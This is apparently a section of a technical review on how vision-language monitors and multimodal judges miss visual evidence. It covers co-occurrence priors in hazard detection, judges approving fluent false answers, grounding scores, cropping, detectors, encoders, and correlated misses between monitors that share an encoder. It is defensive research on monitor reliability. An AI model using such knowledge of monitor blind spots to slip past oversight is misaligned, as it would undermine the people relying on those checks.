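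The photographs are harder to assess than typical photographs of a building site. Cui and colleagues selected them from about 100,000 records partly because a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, was unsure about them. Labelling errors may also account for some of the failures. Reviewers checked 60 difficult multiple-choice questions and kept the original label for 78.3% of them. We can therefore use the failure rates to identify which hazards models have difficulty with, such as faulty scaffolds, but not to estimate how many hazards a monitor would miss in a week.

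### A worker and an excavator

A worker is in danger if an excavator's arm or body can hit them. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether models judge this danger by the worker's position or only by the presence of both worker and machine. The study used 355 pairs of edited photographs, with the same worker close to the excavator in one picture and well away from it in the other. A third version shows the scene without any worker.

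Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported a hazard in 84.5% of the pictures with a nearby worker and 74.1% of those with a distant one. For the most distant quarter of the workers, the rate was 66.3%. InternVL3.5-8B reported a hazard in every picture, including those without a worker.

Zhou then measured how strongly each model favoured the answer "HAZARD" over "SAFE" by subtracting the logit of "SAFE" from the logit of "HAZARD". A positive score means the model favoured "HAZARD".

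| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Score without a worker | −0.79 | 4.77 |
| Change when a distant worker is added | +1.48 | +3.26 |
| Further change when the worker moves close | +0.62 | +1.03 |

Moving the worker closer had the right effect, but too small a one to matter. Adding a distant worker pushed Qwen's average score above zero, and InternVL's score was far above zero from the start. This is a dangerous language prior, because the model has learned to associate workers and excavators together with danger and gives too little weight to the distance between them.

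### Does the model know how far away the worker is?

Zhou concludes that both models detect the worker and the excavator and represent the distance between them, but fail to use it. Linear probes on the language models' internal states distinguished near pictures from far ones with an AUC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, compared with 0.68 and 0.63 for the models' own answers. Both pictures in a pair were always in the same data split, so the probes couldn't succeed by recognising a scene from training.

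The probes could have used a different shortcut. The editing software put the distant worker as far from the excavator as the scene allowed, which will often be near the edge of the picture. A probe that detects a person near the edge would do well without measuring distance. On 140 unedited photographs, the same probe for Qwen had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. Zhou attributes this to the greater variety of real scenes, but the shortcut would also explain it. The evidence that the models represent distance in real photographs is therefore weak.

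Qwen also makes perceptual errors. When asked directly, it confirmed the excavator in 98.2% of the edited pictures but the worker in only 61.7%. Among the pictures with a distant worker, it denied that a worker was visible in 45.4% and reported a hazard in about 76%, so it did both in at least a fifth of these pictures. Some information about the workers must still have affected its hazard reports, because removing the workers from the pictures lowered the rate of those reports to 11.0%.

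Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but make the model miss more workers in danger. Zhou looked for a better correction and found no attention head or neuron that caused the false alarms by itself. Zhou did reduce Qwen's false alarms by shifting its internal state away from "HAZARD" when the probe indicated a distant worker. With 77.5% of real hazards still detected, Qwen then judged 57.5% of safe pictures correctly, compared with 35.5% under a higher threshold. None of the shifts changed any of InternVL's answers, and a correction that relies on this probe is unlikely to work on real photographs.

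The false alarms do occur in real photographs. In the unedited set, Qwen reported a hazard in 65 of the 70 pictures with a worker inside the excavator's operating radius and in 62 of the 70 where the workers kept a safe distance. Its 93% detection rate would look excellent in a test where the safe pictures showed no workers or no excavators. A test of whether a monitor can judge the danger needs safe pictures that show both workers and excavators.

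## Can a multimodal judge check an answer against the image?

Multimodal judges can check an answer against an image, but not reliably. They often approve a fluent answer that makes a false claim about the image, even when they can give the right detail if asked directly. Some judges also fail tests that edit the image, which may mean that they ignore images altogether or that they use the image but don't detect the edit.

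### How a judge's errors spread

A judge receives a question, an image and one or more answers. It may score each answer, pick the better of two or rank several. Developers use judges to compare models, filter training data, choose which answer a user sees and supply the reward in training. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) points out that a judge's errors therefore affect both what reaches users and what the next model learns.

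In one common training method, GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same question and the judge gives each a reward R_i. The method converts the rewards into advantages,

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a photograph shows house number 8. Two answers say "8", and two say "18" with a longer explanation. If the judge gives the correct answers 7 points and the false ones 9, the average is 8 and the standard deviation is 1. The false answers get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones −1, so training teaches the model to misread the number. Random scoring errors would largely cancel out over many examples, but a steady preference for fluent answers would not.

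Using a better judge leads to better answers. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) had models write eight answers to each question and let a judge choose one. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-4o's accuracy on a visual reasoning test rose from 32% to 45%. Across seven judges, the correlation between a judge's score on their benchmark and the quality of the answers it selected was above 0.8.

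### Answers with a false visual claim

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, altered correct answers in two ways. One version got visible details wrong, such as a colour, count or position, but still argued fluently. The other also contained faulty reasoning. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Flex-Judge, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained only on text. Both told the correct answer from the version with both faults with an accuracy above 80%. When only the visual details were wrong, accuracy fell by over 10%. The judges had evidently relied heavily on faulty reasoning as a sign that an answer was wrong.

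Park and colleagues then asked each judge a direct question about the image to sort its errors on the purely visual alterations into two kinds. If the judge got the question wrong, they counted the error as misperception. If it got the question right but still failed to prefer the correct answer, they concluded that it had relied on the answer's text instead of its own perception. Perception-Judge is their retrained version of Flex-Judge.

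| Judge | Misperceives the image | Perceives it but follows the text | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Perception-Judge | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

In all three judges, more than half of the errors look like failures to use perceived information. But the direct question is only an indirect measure of what the judge perceived while judging. A judge that saw nothing would still get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing, and those correct guesses would count as perception. The question also points the judge to the relevant detail. The judge may never have extracted that detail from the image while reading a long answer, and if so, it didn't overrule its own perception.

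*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that judges sometimes have the information and don't use it when scoring. It found that judges sometimes point out an answer's error in their written justification but don't lower the score.

### Training a judge on altered answers

Park and colleagues trained Perception-Judge on about 3,000 examples. For each, they took a correct answer and had a strong model such as GPT-5 list visual details that mattered to the question but were not mentioned in it. The model then wrote two altered versions of the answer, and the researchers discarded any that still reached the right final answer.

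During training, the judge scores all three answers. The correct one should come first, the one with only false visual details second, and the one that also reasons badly last. If k of the three possible pairs are in the wrong order, the reward is

R = 1 − k/3.

The training uses GRPO, which reinforces the better of the judge's rankings of the same three answers. Errors from following the text fell from 14.1% to 7.6%, and errors from misperception fell from 9.4% to 6.7%. Some of this improvement may come from the judge learning to recognise edited text, since the test answers had the same kind of alterations as the training answers. Running the retrained judge without images would show how much.

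The gains were smaller on ordinary answers that people had rated. Excluding ties, agreement with human preferences between two answers rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. For single scores, Park and colleagues report that the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.404 to 0.466, above GPT-4o's 0.439. But their results for the 14 individual tasks average 0.303 before training and 0.350 after, while GPT-4o's average 0.439, as reported. By these averages, Perception-Judge improved but is still behind GPT-4o.

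Training without the altered answers also produced much of the improvement in scoring. With 10,000 training examples each, ordinary pairs of better and worse answers raised the reported correlation from 0.404 to 0.454, and the altered answers with the ranking reward raised it to 0.476. This comparison measures general agreement with people, so it doesn't show whether ordinary pairs would reduce the two kinds of visual error equally well.

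### Editing the image instead of the answer

Khanbayov and Kurban keep the answer fixed and change the picture. Suppose the tallest bar in a chart is red and an answer says it is blue. Recolouring the bar blue makes the false answer true, so a judge that checks the image should reverse its verdict. A verdict could also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the bar's colour, so the researchers also re-encode the picture without changing its content. The grounding score is

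G = F − N,

where F is the share of verdicts that change after the truth-flipping edit and N is the share that change after the harmless one. A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that always follows it scores 1. The score measures whether the judge uses the image, not whether it is right. A judge that always gave the opposite of the correct verdict would also score 1.

A low score is ambiguous because an edit can change the judge's verdict only if it changes how the judge reads the image. If the judge still reads the recoloured bar as red, it will keep rejecting the answer even though it looked at the chart. It will also keep its verdict if it detects the blue but a language prior outweighs that evidence. Khanbayov and Kurban call this problem the perceptibility confound.

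A test on the original picture resolves part of the ambiguity. The judge scores a correct answer and one with an injected visual error, and the detection rate D is the share of cases where the correct answer scores higher. The two texts should be equally plausible, so a judge that ignores the image can't prefer the correct one more than half the time. A detection rate clearly above 50% therefore shows that the judge uses the image, even if its grounding score is low.

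### Calculating the missed edits

Let r be the share of original pictures in which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, and r′ the same share for edited pictures. Under Khanbayov and Kurban's assumptions, the judge prefers the correct answer exactly when it reads the original correctly, so D = r. The false answer looks wrong on the original picture and right on the edited one only if the judge reads the edit correctly, so F = r′. Since F = G + N, the rate of missed edits is

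r − r′ = (D − G) − N.

For Gemini 3.5 Flash, D is 0.87 and G is 0.70, a gap of 0.17. Khanbayov and Kurban report a missed-edit rate of 0.14, so N must be about 0.03. The judge read about 87% of the original details and 73% of the edited ones. Someone who saw only the grounding score would underestimate by 17 points how well the judge reads ordinary pictures.

The figure of 0.14 is a net rate, so the true rate of missed edits can be higher. For example, the formula would also give 0.14 if the judge read the original correctly but missed the edit in 20% of all cases, and misread the original but read the edited picture correctly in another 6%.

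The formula also assumes that a judge never misreads the original as showing the exact false value in the answer. This is reasonable for the height of a bar, but it fails for a yes-or-no detail, where every misreading produces the false value. Two of the four datasets, HallusionBench and MathVista, have such details. On ChartQA, where the assumption is more plausible, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a detection rate of 0.72, a grounding score of 0.61 and a missed-edit rate of 0.11.

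### Nine judges

The table gives each judge's average over the four datasets. VisualPRM-8B is trained to score reasoning steps, and the others are general models.

| Judge | Detection | Grounding | Gap | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
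| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Detection exceeded grounding in 32 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, equalled it in three, and fell below it in one, on MathVista. It was higher for every judge on the two larger datasets, ChartQA (100 examples) and HallusionBench (104). MathVista has only 16 examples and ScienceQA has 22, but each counts as much in the averages as the larger sets. Khanbayov and Kurban had already seen detection exceed grounding when they derived the formula, so they wrote down their prediction and then tested it on a new judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. The prediction held on all four datasets.

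Eight of the nine judges are a generation old. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the only recent one, scores highest on detection and grounding, but one model is too few to tell whether newer judges miss fewer edits.

The audit also shows that a blank image is a poor control for judges, because it can overstate how much their verdicts depend on what a picture contains. The four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the researchers blanked the picture, but only 57% when the researchers substituted a picture from a different question, even though the answers no longer matched what was shown.

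### Detecting an error without changing the verdict

The clearest false alarm in Khanbayov and Kurban's study is Llama-3.2-Vision judging answers on ScienceQA. Each question shows a map of the United States with one state highlighted and asks for its capital. On the original maps, the judge scored the correct answer above the false one in all 22 cases, for a detection rate of 1.00. When the researchers moved the highlight to make the false answer true, the judge's verdict never changed, so its grounding score was 0.00.

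The judge's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit, even though by the formula it missed every edit. The score rarely crossed the threshold between approval and rejection, so the verdict usually stayed the same. Detection compares two scores, while grounding depends on whether one score crosses the threshold. For example, a judge that gives correct answers 9 points and false ones 8 detects every error, but it approves both if the pass mark is 5.

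Whether the low score indicates a real problem therefore depends on how a developer uses the judge. The detection rate is the relevant figure for choosing the better of two answers, but the unchanged verdicts are a reason for concern if the developer accepts every answer above a fixed score.

The case also casts doubt on direct questions as a measure of perception. When Khanbayov and Kurban asked Llama-3.2-Vision to report the relevant detail on the original maps, its accuracy was 0.86 below its detection rate. It ranked the answers correctly on all 22 maps, so it must have reported the detail correctly on only about three. Park and colleagues' method would class most of the 22 as cases where the judge misperceived the image.

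Clues in the text don't seem to explain the perfect detection rate. In an early version of the ScienceQA test, judges without the image caught nearly every error, because the false capital usually wasn't one of the answer options. After the researchers fixed this, judges without the image caught only 36% to 64% of the errors, which is far below 100% even with only 22 examples.

The evidence for most of the other false alarms is weaker. Khanbayov and Kurban count six combinations with a grounding score below 0.20 and a detection rate above 0.5. Only two exceed 0.5 by more than the margin of error: Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench, with a detection rate of 0.71. The other four range from 0.51 to 0.58.

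Neither measure predicted which judges would choose visually wrong answers. When eight of the judges picked the best of several answers about charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a visually wrong one 11% of the time, VisualPRM-8B 42% and Llama-3.2-Vision 71%. VisualPRM-8B made this error more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite having a much higher grounding score. Eight judges are too few to rule out a relationship, and the study doesn't test whether a low grounding score leads to worse training or oversight.

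### How judges compare with people

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), an early benchmark, has 5,211 examples, each with a better and a worse answer. The best judges at the time picked the better answer in 72% of them. Such scores don't always reflect how well a judge checks answers against the image. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that its own reward models' results on the benchmark's safety and bias questions were an artefact of answer length.

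The successor benchmark by Hu and colleagues has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. Three tasks involve judging generated or edited images, and the fourth, multimodal reasoning, involves judging answers to questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% to 80% on the four tasks, while people scored over 90%. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) later reported a slightly higher average than Gemini 3 Pro's for a much smaller judge trained to describe the images and check each claim against its description before scoring.

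| Judge | Average of four tasks | Multimodal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MJ1 | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 62.9% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 51.9% |

MJ1's 0.7-point lead is within the margin of error, and Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than MJ1 on the task closest to checking an answer against an image. Size alone doesn't make a model a good judge, since MJ1 uses only 3 billion parameters at a time and Qwen3-VL's 235-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than its 32-billion-parameter version.

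Hu and colleagues chose the pairs in a way that widens the gap between models and people. For the three image-generation tasks, they dropped pairs on which nine judge models almost all agreed, which removed easy questions. They also dropped pairs on which the human annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference, which raised human agreement.

On the reasoning task, judges also favoured answers that contained images. GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time when the better answer included an image and the worse one was only text, but 38.9% of the time when the text-only answer was better. Gemini 3 Pro had the same bias, with a gap of 17.9 points. A majority vote over nine runs raised the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models by only about one point and did not improve Qwen3-VL's, which suggests that most of the errors recur from run to run.

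### Newer judges and inserted errors

Khan and colleagues tested more recent judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning set to its highest level. The researchers inserted errors into more than 4,000 written answers and generated images, and people checked that each error deserved a lower score. In some settings, the judges missed more than half of the errors. They had particular trouble with spatial relations and other fine details, and more reasoning didn't consistently help.

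Judges were most reliable when comparing two answers side by side and least reliable when scoring one answer alone. The real difference may be larger than the results show, because Khan and colleagues count an error in single scoring as missed only if the score stays exactly the same. If a judge raises its score after an error is inserted, the error counts as detected. A developer who uses single scores as a training reward is using the format in which these judges miss the most errors.

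## What restores lost information?

A remedy helps only if it acts at or before the point of loss, or brings in evidence by another route. If shrinking a photograph erased a pistol, longer reasoning or a larger language model won't help, because both start from vectors that no longer contain information about it. Enlarging that part of the original photograph would help, and a separate detector might. If information about the pistol reached the language model but the answer didn't reflect it, a sharper picture may not help, but training or a different prompt might.

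### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning can't add evidence about the picture, but it may help the model use more of the evidence it has. *Unleashing Perception-Time Scaling to Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how much it helps. Its benchmark, DisTANCE, has 300 questions about drawings of coloured shapes. A typical question asks for the height of the image, measured in units of the red circle's radius. The main score averages the shares of answers within 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the true value.

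Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 21.5%, and five models trained to reason at length scored 19.5% to 27.0%. Two of the reasoning models wrote longer responses than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but used hardly any more tokens to describe the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 199 tokens per response, of which 17.6% (about 35 tokens) described shapes or measurements. The two reasoning models averaged 322 and 259 tokens, with 12.4% (about 40) and 13.5% (about 35) on shapes or measurements. This fits the result from Humanity's First Exam, where longer reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text.

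Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to measure in steps. The model picks a segment of the drawing as its unit, lays it along the target distance again and again, and writes the length as a row of symbols, one for each tenth of a unit. Only then does it calculate the answer. It learned this from 6,000 worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning with the reward

r = exp(−3 |o − d| / d),

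where o is the model's answer and d the true value. An answer that is 10% off earns 0.74, and one that is 50% off earns 0.22.

| Training | Within 10% of the true value | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 21.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on direct answers | 40.7% | 70.7% |
| Worked examples and reinforcement learning, ordinary reasoning | 37.7% | 71.3% |
| Worked examples and reinforcement learning, measuring in steps | 64.7% | 88.3% |

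Training on direct answers produced more than half of the improvement, so a lack of training on the task caused much of the original failure. With the same two stages of training, measuring in steps also raised high-precision accuracy 27 points above ordinary reasoning.

The skill of measuring in steps carried over only partly to other tasks. In drawings with unfamiliar shapes, such as pentagons, the model trained to measure in steps estimated lengths to within 10% on 20.0% of questions, compared with 19.0% for the model trained on direct answers. Adding the measuring examples to maths training raised eight scores on general benchmarks by 0.3 to 2.7 points. A monitor that judges distances on a building site would probably need training on data from building sites.

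### Looking again

Cropping, unlike longer reasoning, sends the encoder a new input, so it can recover detail that was averaged away when the system shrank the whole picture. The 80-pixel pistol in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to 6.7 pixels when the system scales the picture to a width of 336. If the model instead crops a region 400 pixels wide around the pistol and scales that to 336, the pistol is 67 pixels wide and spans almost five patches.

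Yao and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 63.4% without cropping and 69.3% when it could crop on ScreenSpot-Pro, which asks a model to locate a described element in a large screenshot. They then trained the model to crop well and tested which part of the crops helped. To do this, they edited what the trained model's record of its crops showed and let the model answer from the edited record, with the original picture always available.

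| What the record contained | ScreenSpot-Pro | PerceptionBench |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of the crops only | 70.6% | 49.9% |
| Crops at their original size | 68.8% | 52.2% |
| Enlarged crops | 81.2% | 59.7% |

Most of the benefit came from enlarging the crops, which adds no new detail but spreads the existing detail over more patches and so over more visual tokens. The system accepted pictures of up to 16.8 million pixels, so it could process even a 12-megapixel photograph without shrinking it. Zooming can therefore help even when no pixels were lost, if the detail was too cramped for the encoder to represent well. The table may exaggerate the effect, because the model had trained with enlarged crops but not with the other two kinds of record.

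A model crops the right place only if something there already looks suspicious, and a pistol 6.7 pixels wide may not. A monitor can avoid this problem by cropping every region in a fixed grid, but this takes more computation and creates more chances for a false alarm. For video, the equivalent of cropping is to retrieve more frames from the recording, as HD-Guard does when its small model reports a possible danger.

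### Learning where to look from screenshots

Yao and colleagues trained their models only on screenshots, but the models also got better at answering questions about other images. Each training example paired an instruction with a box around the correct screen element. The models first learned to imitate 10,000 successful crop sequences from a larger model, then trained with reinforcement learning. The encoder and connector stayed frozen.

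One part of the reward measured how well the best crop matched the target box:

u = area(crop ∩ target) / area(crop ∪ target).

A crop that contains the whole target but is 20 times as large has an overlap of only 0.05. The researchers therefore added a bonus for crops that covered the centre of a small target. The model received this bonus only if its final location was right, and repeated or extra crops reduced it.

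On PerceptionBench, Qwen3.8-27B rose from 46.6% to 52.6% after imitation and to 59.7% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 38.6% to 42.1% and then 45.1% over the same two stages. For Qwen3.8-27B, reinforcement learning added 11.8 points on comparisons and 10.3 on attributes but nothing on depth, perhaps because judging depth requires the surroundings that a crop removes.

The reward for good crops seems to have been necessary for the transfer. When training rewarded Qwen3.5-35B-A3B only for the correct final location and format, its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose slightly, from 78.6% to 79.2%, but its PerceptionBench score fell from 42.1% to 40.9%. With the full reward, it scored 80.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 45.1% on PerceptionBench. A model can find a button even after a useless crop, so rewarding only the button's location also reinforces useless crops.

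### Writing down the details first

Small language models often extract more from a picture than their direct answers show. Endo and Yeung-Levy's visual extraction tuning trains them to write down the relevant details. To make the training data, they turned each question and its answer into a statement, such as "The plate is made of plastic", and had Qwen3-VL-8B write a detailed description of the picture that included it. The small model learned to produce such descriptions from the picture and a list of things to look for. In the full system, Extract+Think, a second, text-only model reasons step by step from the description.

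Compared with training on captions alone, extraction tuning on 382,000 examples raised the MMStar score from 40.4% to 44.0% with a 0.6-billion-parameter describer and from 44.4% to 49.0% with a 1.7-billion-parameter describer. An 8-billion-parameter model answered the questions in both cases. The table shows the complete system with a 1.7-billion-parameter describer and a 4-billion-parameter reasoner.

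| System | Familiar kinds of question | MMStar | MMStar, fine-grained perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-billion model answering directly | 76.8% | 40.9% | 35.1% |
| Describer trained on captions, then reasoning | 80.0% | 49.0% | 37.6% |
| Extract+Think | 85.3% | 52.6% | 47.8% |

Comparing the second and third rows is fairer, because both use the extra reasoning model. Extraction tuning helped most on fine-grained perception, where it added 10 points. Some of that gain may reflect knowledge copied from Qwen3-VL-8B, a stronger model that wrote the training descriptions.

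Because everything passes through text, the reasoner loses whatever the description omits. In one example, three people were playing guitar, but the description mentioned two guitarists and a third musician "playing an instrument", so the reasoner answered two. In another, the question was about the shoes of the player closest to the camera, but the description gave the colour of another player's shoes, and the reasoner used that. The system is also slower because its two models generate far more text than one model answering directly.

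In a monitor built this way, the describer's instructions should list every item the policy forbids. The operator could also give the second model the picture along with the description, so that it might still notice details the description omits.

### Adding a detector

A separate detector bypasses the encoder, the connector and the language model. In *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification*, Adil, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined the detector YOLOv11n with six small vision-language models. The detector finds workers and ten kinds of machine. The system adds the type and position of each detected object to the prompt, and the vision-language model then looks for four kinds of hazard in the image. The detector takes only 2.5 milliseconds per image.

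Adding the detector raised F1 for all six models on 1,833 photographs. The best, Gemma-3 4B, went from 34.5% to 50.6%. Its precision rose from 24.5% to 60.1%, but its recall fell from 57.0% to 43.7%. For every 100 hazards, the model alone would catch 57 and raise about 176 false alarms. With the detector, it would raise only about 29 false alarms but catch 44 hazards, 13 fewer than before.

The detector recognises no guardrails, helmets, open trenches or bare wires, although the hazards include falls, missing protective equipment and unsafe ground. Adil and colleagues attribute the lower recall to the prompt, which directs the model towards hazards near the detected objects. The detector also found only 87.5% of workers and 73.6% of dump trucks in its own test.

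An operator who cares most about missed hazards could let the detector raise alarms independently. For example, a detector trained to find pistols could trigger a review whenever it detects one, whatever the vision-language model's output. This can only add detections, but it also adds the detector's false alarms.

### Better encoders

When the encoder drops the cue, retraining it can help a great deal, as it did with hidden text. In *FineViT*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea more broadly by training a new encoder from scratch at high resolution. They train it first on billions of pictures with rewritten, detailed captions, then on more than 450 million captions of smaller regions. If the encoder drops a detail that a caption mentions, the training loss rises.

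*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a stronger encoder improved the ability to tell similar categories apart but had limited effect on general benchmarks, while a better language model improved both about equally. A company that compares average scores would therefore tend to overlook the encoder and spend its money on the language model, even if its monitor has trouble telling a pistol from a stapler.

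### Training on pixels and text together

Some developers have dropped the separate encoder. Their models use a simple learned layer to turn raw image patches into tokens, which the language model processes along with text. This removes the losses built into a pretrained encoder, but the language model has to learn visual features from scratch.

Models without a visual encoder need a lot of training to match models that have one. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched models with and without an encoder at 11 sizes. At the largest compute budget they fitted, the models with an encoder needed 62% as much computation to reach the same loss on text that accompanies images. The gap narrowed with scale, and they predict that it closes at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, far below the roughly 10²⁵ they estimate for Kimi K2.5. Models without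 an encoder should catch up first on science figures, then on charts, and considerably later on screenshots, text in images and captions, which depend most on perception. These predictions are all extrapolations, and they concern the loss, which can fall without better vision.

To measure how much the images contribute, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical models in *More Than Seeing* with blank padding in place of the images. The padding raised the loss by 3.4% at the smallest training budget and 8.1% at the largest, so models without an encoder use images more as training grows. This measure can't show whether they also pick up small details.

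*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* comes closer to perception by measuring how much a model depends on the arrangement of a picture:

layout information = loss with shuffled patches − loss with the real picture.

Reading requires the characters in order, so it depends on layout information. On documents, the paper's own small models without an encoder had 0.04 to 0.07 nats of layout information. When the answer contained digits from the document, the image raised their accuracy by at most 3.4 points, compared with 27.5 points for a similar model with a SigLIP 2 encoder. The large public models Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL also have no separate encoder, but they had 0.53 to 0.76 nats. Recent large public models with an encoder had 0.65 to 0.82.

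The closest comparison on visual questions comes from Meta. In *Tuna-2*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model with and without a SigLIP 2 encoder. The table also includes Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has an encoder.

| Benchmark | With SigLIP 2 | Without an encoder | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* (details in large pictures) | 57.6 | 59.2 | 71.2 |
| CountBench (counting) | 77.8 | 81.7 | 74.1 |
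| MMVP (CLIP-blind pairs) | 74.7 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 78.3 | 79.7 | 83.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the encoder helps with fine-grained perception. The differences all favor the version without an encoder, but they are small, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B beats both versions on V* by at least 12 points. Training data and image resolution may matter more than whether a model has a separate encoder.

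Models without a separate encoder can still lose a cue at an early stage. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, found that the early layers of Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small behave like encoders. These layers process images and sound in largely the same way whatever else is in the prompt, and when probed, they resembled several popular encoders. A researcher can look for early losses in such a model by placing a probe after these layers.

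### A test for a monitor or judge

The tests should use edited pairs made from the kind of pictures the monitor will check. For a judge, each picture needs two answers that differ in one visual detail. The operator then runs five tests.

The operator first runs a blind control, which tests the monitor without the picture. If the monitor does as well this way, its score doesn't measure perception. The operator then measures recall separately for each object size and event length, along with false alarms on the versions without the cue. Object size should be given in pixels after any downscaling. With 200 pictures per size, a recall near 80% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

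The third test is a probe on the encoder's output. The probe should keep the tokens' positions, and the operator should test it on scenes it wasn't trained on. The probe requires access to the model's internal vectors. With a closed model, the operator can instead submit an enlarged crop and see whether the verdict changes.

In the fourth test, the operator asks a direct question in a new conversation, such as "Is there a pistol in this picture?" The operator asks it about both versions so that a model can't pass by always saying yes. Finally, the operator repeats everything several times, with small changes to the picture and the wording.

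| Result | Likely fault | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Misses small objects but catches them in enlarged crops | Too few pixels or patches | Crops, tiles or a detector |
| Misses only short events | Frame sampling | More frames |
| A good probe fails even on large, clear cues | Encoder | A retrained or different encoder, or a detector |
| A probe succeeds before the connector but not after it | Possibly the connector | Connector retraining; for video, a connector that preserves time steps |
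| The probe succeeds but the direct question fails | Connector or unused information | Training on the cue, or perceiving in steps |
| The direct question succeeds but the verdict is wrong | Policy, or how the model weighs the evidence | A separate question about each cue, or training on labelled verdicts; for a judge, retraining on altered answers |
| Errors change from run to run | Unstable answers | Several runs, with an alarm if any run raises one |

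One monitor can show several of these results at once, for instance one with small weapons and another with brief shoves. After each repair, the operator should rerun the tests on new pictures and check recall and false alarms separately. The detector on the building sites was a clear success by F1 alone, but F1 can hide a poor result on either measure.

### Why a second model may miss the same things

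A common safeguard is to have a second model check the first. If both use the same frozen encoder on the same version of the picture, their language models receive identical vectors, so a pistol lost in encoding is missing for both.

Suppose two monitors share an encoder that loses the cue in 8% of pictures, and each monitor's language model independently misses it in about 2% of the rest. Each monitor then misses about 10%. Both would miss the same picture about 1% of the time if all their errors were independent, but with the shared encoder they both miss it just over 8% of the time. The second monitor therefore catches only about a fifth of the first one's misses. Similarly, a judge that shares an encoder with the model it grades may approve a false description because it lacks the same detail.

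Different encoders can also have similar gaps, since training on similar captions can lead them to drop the same details. According to *From Pixels to Words* (2026), the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen-VL families share the same basic design. Probes have recovered angles from encoders like CLIP and SigLIP, so the paper overstates the loss when it claims that they keep a picture's general meaning but discard texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure. Language models can also share biases about what a scene usually contains, which may be why models from three companies all got the plough chains wrong.

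An operator can measure how often two monitors miss the same pictures. Let m₁ and m₂ be their miss rates on the same test set, and m₁₂ the share of pictures that both miss. If their errors were independent, m₁₂ would be about m₁ × m₂. Some pictures are harder for every model, so m₁₂ will usually be higher. If m₁₂ is close to the smaller of m₁ and m₂, the second monitor adds almost nothing, and a detector or a model that receives enlarged crops is likely to be a better choice.
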